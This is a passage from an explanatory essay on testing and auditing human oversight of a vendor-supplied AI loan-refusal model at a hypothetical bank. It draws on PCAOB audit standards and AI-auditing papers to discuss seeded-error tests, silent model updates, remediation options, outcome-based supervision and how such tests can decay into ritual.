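The 95 per cent covers only the risk that the sample happens to be unrepresentative. PCAOB's *AS 2315* separates this sampling risk from every other source of error in an audit. If the planted files look odd, or the experts got some of the right answers wrong, a larger sample won't help.

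### When to test again

The calculation assumes that the cases the bank tested come from the same process as the cases it wants to draw conclusions about. A sample taken in January reflects the model, workload and staff at that time. If the vendor replaces the model in March, reviewers who have learned to spot misread payslips may be checking a model that reads payslips well but confuses people with the same name.

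The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of an automated control if they verify that the control has not changed and keep testing the procedures that govern changes. According to the standard, this can work especially well for purchased software that the vendor doesn't allow customers to modify. The bank can't modify the hosted model either, but the vendor can, and doesn't tell the bank when it does. The bank therefore has no basis for relying on last year's result unless it checks for silent updates itself.

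*Frontier AI Auditing* describes conclusions from the shortest audits as having a short half-life, and in its third level, certifications degrade automatically when something material changes. The bank could adopt the same rule for its reviewers' results, which would expire when any of these happens:

- The vendor changes the model, or the bank detects a change that the vendor did not announce.
- The bank changes the model's instructions, its data sources or the screen that reviewers see.
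- The number of files per reviewer rises by more than a set amount, such as 20 per cent.
- A large share of the reviewers are new, or the manager who backed them when they disagreed with the model leaves.
- The applicants change, because of a new product, a new region or a recession.
- The bank changes reviewers' targets or bonuses.
- A serious error reaches a customer, or several appeals succeed for the same reason.
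- Twelve months pass without any of the above.

The 20 per cent and the twelve months are judgement calls. A bank whose vendor updates every month can't run a full test each time, so it could start with its panel of past cases and plant new errors only if the model's mistakes have changed in kind or number.

### The verdict on the bank

An assessor needs three verdicts (pass, fail and not tested), because a missing result is different from a failed one. The PCAOB makes the same distinction for audits. If someone restricts what an auditor can examine, she must withdraw or decline to give an opinion, even if everything she did see was in order.

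The bank also shows reviewers a chart of the main reasons for the model's outputs, but it has never tested the chart. Its validators approved the model 14 months ago.

| Capacity | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A chart with each recommendation; no test of whether it is faithful or useful | Not shown |
| Access | Inputs and outputs only; no notice of updates | Fails |
| Challenge by reviewers | 15 of 60 planted errors caught | Fails |
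| Challenge by validators | One approval, for a model the vendor may since have replaced | Not shown |
| Challenge by applicants | 0.3 per cent of refusals contested | Not shown |
| **Overall** | Complete file | **Not effective** |

The board still has to decide what to do about the capacities that nobody has tested. The US government's audit office offers a cautious approach in its financial audit manual (GAO, 2026). When auditors estimate how wrong a set of accounts could be, the manual's template treats every untested amount as 100 per cent overstated. This stops an organisation from getting credit for what it didn't examine, but it isn't a finding that the amounts are wrong. By the same logic, when the bank works out how many errors could reach customers, it should assume that the untested chart helps nobody.

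Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 recommended refusals are wrong. Reviewers who catch 25 per cent of them stop 250, and the other 750 go out. If reviewers overturn no correct refusals, the bank sends 19,750 refusal letters and about 59 people contest them. Even if all 59 were wrongly refused and win, appeals correct only 8 per cent of the errors the reviewers missed, and about 690 people remain wrongly refused.

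The low rate of contestation isn't a failure in itself. If only 200 recommendations were wrong, 150 would get past the reviewers, and 60 appeals could in principle correct 40 per cent of those. To estimate how many errors actually got past the reviewers, the bank would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody contested.

Under audit rules, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the control will fail to stop an error, and on how large that error could be. The PCAOB states explicitly that severity does not depend on whether an error has already occurred, so the bank could not defend itself under these rules by replying that no customer has come to serious harm.

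The bank needs a standard for judging whether a 25 per cent catch rate is good enough. It could set one by deciding how many wrong refusals a year it could defend to its customers and supervisor. If the model makes E errors a year and the bank will tolerate T, reviewers have to catch at least 1 − T/E of them. With 1,000 errors and a tolerance of 200, they have to catch 80 per cent, which is far above the top of the interval around the 25 per cent figure. With the same tolerance, a 25 per cent catch rate would be enough only if the model made no more than about 267 errors a year, or 1.3 per cent of its recommendations.

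### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

Only some weaknesses in oversight can be offset, depending on whether its parts work as steps in one process or as separate layers.

When oversight depends on a series of steps, their success rates multiply. If reviewers notice 90 per cent of errors and reject 90 per cent of those, and the software carries out half of the rejections, the process stops about 41 per cent of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5). Training reviewers to notice every error would raise this to only 45 per cent, while repairing the software so that it carried out every rejection would raise it to 81 per cent. If the software carried out no rejections, the process would stop no errors, however good the reviewers were.

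Adding a separate check can reduce the share of errors missed. If reviewers miss 75 per cent of errors and an automated check misses 40 per cent, both miss only 30 per cent, provided that their misses are independent. Often they are not. For example, if the file contains another person's debt, the reviewer and the software may both accept it because neither has any information that contradicts it.

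PCAOB similarly treats a company's financial controls as ineffective if there is even one material weakness, however good the other controls are. But auditors deciding whether a weakness is material take other controls into account if those are precise enough to catch an important error. A monthly report on average refusal rates wouldn't make up for reviewers who miss a misread payslip, because one applicant's payslip would hardly change the average.

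At the bank, the reviewers are the only check between the model and the letter, and nothing else makes up for the low share of errors they catch. Better access would help validators find out why the model goes wrong, but neither that access nor the complete file catches errors by itself.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) also treats the question as a moral one and proposes a two-stage rule. An assessor first rules out any use of AI that fails minimum conditions for people's rights, then weighs accuracy, cost and other merits among the uses that remain. On this view, having a more accurate model than before doesn't excuse a bank for lacking any real way to correct a wrong refusal. The paper is a conceptual argument without data, and people will disagree about which conditions belong in the minimum. But the bank should at least choose those conditions before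 it combines everything into one score, where very good paperwork could cancel out a very bad catch rate.

### The choices when oversight fails

The bank has six main options. The table estimates how many wrong refusals would get past the reviewers each year, starting from 750.

| Option | What changes | Wrong refusals that go out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the use | Staff decide the 4,000 hardest cases without the model, which contained 600 of its 1,000 errors | 300, plus any that staff make themselves |
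| Lower the volume | Half as many files per reviewer; suppose the catch rate rises to 50 per cent | 500 |
| Change the contract | Notice of updates, fixed versions, a right to test | 750 at first |
| Use a simpler model | Reviewers can follow the calculation | Unknown until the bank tests one on its own data |
| Add automated checks | Software compares the income figure with the payslip and catches 60 per cent of errors | 300 |
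| Withdraw | The bank returns to its old process | Whatever the old process produced |

**Narrowing the use** works quickly if errors are concentrated in a group the bank can identify, such as self-employed applicants. A more radical version would let the model recommend only approvals, so nobody is refused on its advice. The bank would have to watch for bad loans instead.

**Lowering the volume** is expensive, since halving each reviewer's caseload roughly doubles the number of reviewers needed. The 50 per cent in the table is a guess, and the bank should test it before hiring anyone.

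**Changing the contract** doesn't stop any errors in the short run, but without it a single model update from the vendor can undo every other improvement. Negotiations take time, so the bank needs a deadline after which it will leave the vendor if there is no agreement.

A simpler model may solve several problems at once. Reviewers can check an interpretable model's reasoning against the file, and if the bank builds the model itself, nobody else can change it.

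**Automated checks** are probably the best value for catching errors of fact. Fatigue doesn't affect them, and the bank can test them with the same planted files. They are much less useful for errors of judgement, and a check that runs on the same vendor's model may miss the same errors.

**Withdrawing** the model is the right choice if errors do irreversible harm or if nothing else can work soon enough. It requires an old process that still works, which the bank may no longer have if its experienced underwriters have left. The old process may also have wrongly refused more people than the model does, so the bank should measure its wrongful refusals before assuming that withdrawal is safe.

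Combining options often works better than relying heavily on one. If the bank takes the hardest cases away from the model and adds the payslip check, the model makes 400 errors. Reviewers miss 300 of them, and the check misses 120 of those 300. That is below the tolerance of 200 even if the reviewers don't improve, although staff may use up the remaining 80 with their own mistakes. The result also assumes that the check and the reviewers miss different cases and that each performs as well on the easier files.

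The bank could make both changes within weeks while it negotiates with the vendor. It should then plant a new set of errors once the new arrangement has become routine. It also has to deal with the people it has already refused, because improving the process won't undo past wrong refusals, which run at 750 a year, or about 62 a month.

### Judging outcomes instead of documents

The bank's experience seems to support people who want supervisors to stop asking for more documents. Juneja and Sane (2026) make this case for banking in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, an article on The Leap Blog. Supervisors could inspect an old scorecard because it was short, static and in the bank's possession. A rented AI model changes often and gives varying answers, and neither the bank nor the supervisor can fully inspect it. If supervisors respond by demanding more explanations and validation papers,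 compliance costs will rise, and banks will choose models that are easy to document or put off using AI.

They propose that supervisors judge results by default and leave the methods to the bank. This requires results that people can observe, trace to a cause and reverse. Whether an AI system meets these conditions depends largely on how the bank builds it, so regulators should require banks to build it in, using three kinds of measures:

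- Records of every decision, including the model version, the information it received and any human override.
- Limits on what the system may do, updates that reach only a few cases at first, and a tested way to return to the previous version.
- Probes, such as submitting two applications that are identical except for details that hint at race or gender.

Their main example is a model that decides which overdue borrowers get a phone call from a person and which get automated messages. The model keeps adjusting itself to recover more money per rupee spent. A fault would affect thousands of accounts before a quarterly review found it. If the bank keeps a small share of accounts on the old method, it can compare the two continuously. It might see, for example, that overall recovery is improving while one group of borrowers gets fewer calls and does worse. It could then switch back the same day.

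This is a good approach to the invented bank's problem, because a complete file would not protect the bank from a bad result. Supervisors would ask to see the 15 out of 60. Juneja and Sane support the approach with an argument and examples, but they give no evidence that banks under such a regime have made fewer mistakes.

Their proposal keeps more documents and explanations than the contrast suggests. The decision records are documents, though more useful than a policy. Under the proposal, every adverse decision would also come with a reason and a statement of what would have changed it, because the bank's average results are little help to a refused applicant.

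The authors accept that judging by outcomes fails when harm is hard to observe, irreversible, delayed or spread across the whole financial system. Several of these conditions apply to loan refusals. Nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and the credit-bureau checks that Juneja and Sane suggest only partly fill that gap. The bank also can't trace a bad month to a model version if the vendor never tells it about updates, so it would need the contract change before supervisors could judge it fairly by results.

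Rare harm is hard to rule out even when people can observe it. Quality Digest (2017) explains the rule of three, a rule of thumb that if n cases produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To show that a serious error affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 refusals, the bank would need 30,000 refusals without such an error. At 20,000 refusals a year, this would take 18 months, and the vendor will probably have changed the model several times by then.

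For such cases, Juneja and Sane would keep rules about process, such as automatic cut-offs, limits on autonomy, and a requirement that banks not all rely on similar models. This division makes sense because a document promising a result adds little if the supervisor can measure that result. Rules about how the bank works are the only protection left when nobody can measure the result in time, so the supervisor should test whether the bank follows them. For example, it can trigger an automatic cut-off in a drill instead of reading a description of it.

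### Whether the tests would become a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power gave a reason to doubt all of this in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that audits often examine an organisation's control systems more than its actual work, and that they produce reassurance whether or not anything has improved. He also argued that organisations learn to make themselves easy to audit. A seeded-error test could go the same way, and in five years the bank might have a certificate on file that its reviewers passed, without their reviews being any better.

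The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) cites early critiques which found that formal audit reports can still be weak if nobody has clearly specified the criteria, the relevant evidence and the tests of risk. A law that merely required banks to "test their reviewers" would probably have the same problem.

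The managers can also game the test without cheating openly, for example by reusing old files, choosing easy errors or cutting the caseload during test week. Suppose reviewers recognise 20 of the 60 planted files because the bank has used them before. They catch all 20 but still only 25 per cent of the other 40, which makes 30 out of 60. The catch rate has doubled from 25 to 50 per cent without any benefit to applicants.

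The bank can check for this by reporting the catch rates for new and reused errors separately. In the example, reviewers would catch the errors in 100 per cent of the recognised files and 25 per cent of the rest, and the gap would reveal the problem. Three other precautions make gaming harder.

The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the nature, timing and extent of their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. At the bank, tests have to be unpredictable to managers as well as reviewers, since managers control the caseload. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes regular unannounced inspections in its highest level of assurance.

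Someone other than the bank should choose the errors and keep the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* requires, from its third level up, that the money come from a source other than the company being audited, because an auditor who depends on the company for future contracts has a reason to be lenient. It also recommends secure test environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests. It roughly estimates that even a lowest-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, but that is for examining a frontier AI developer, and planting 60 loan files should cost far less. Juneja and Sane suggest that supervisors build their own collection of test cases from incidents and complaints across all banks. A small bank would then not have to pay for its own.

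Banks should publish how many errors the testers planted, how many the reviewers caught and what the bank changed afterwards, because every bank looks good if it publishes only its passes. This creates an incentive to plant easy errors, since a bank with a harder test will look worse. Using the same cases at every bank reduces the problem, as does penalising banks for leaving a fault in place rather than for finding it. Banks should not reveal which false documents got through until they have fixed the weakness, or the report will help fraudsters.

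Even with these precautions, a better score may not mean better oversight, because that also depends on what the bank fixes. For attacks on AI models, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* asks auditors to verify that developers fixed the cause of a failure and not only the particular prompts that exposed it. The bank could raise its next score by teaching reviewers to look for a misplaced decimal point in a payslip, but still not give them time to read the rest of the file.

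A board can tell whether its test has become a formality by checking what changed after the last bad result. If reviewers catch about a quarter of the errors three years in a row, and the caseload, the screen and the contract all stay the same, the test is a formality even if its figures are accurate.
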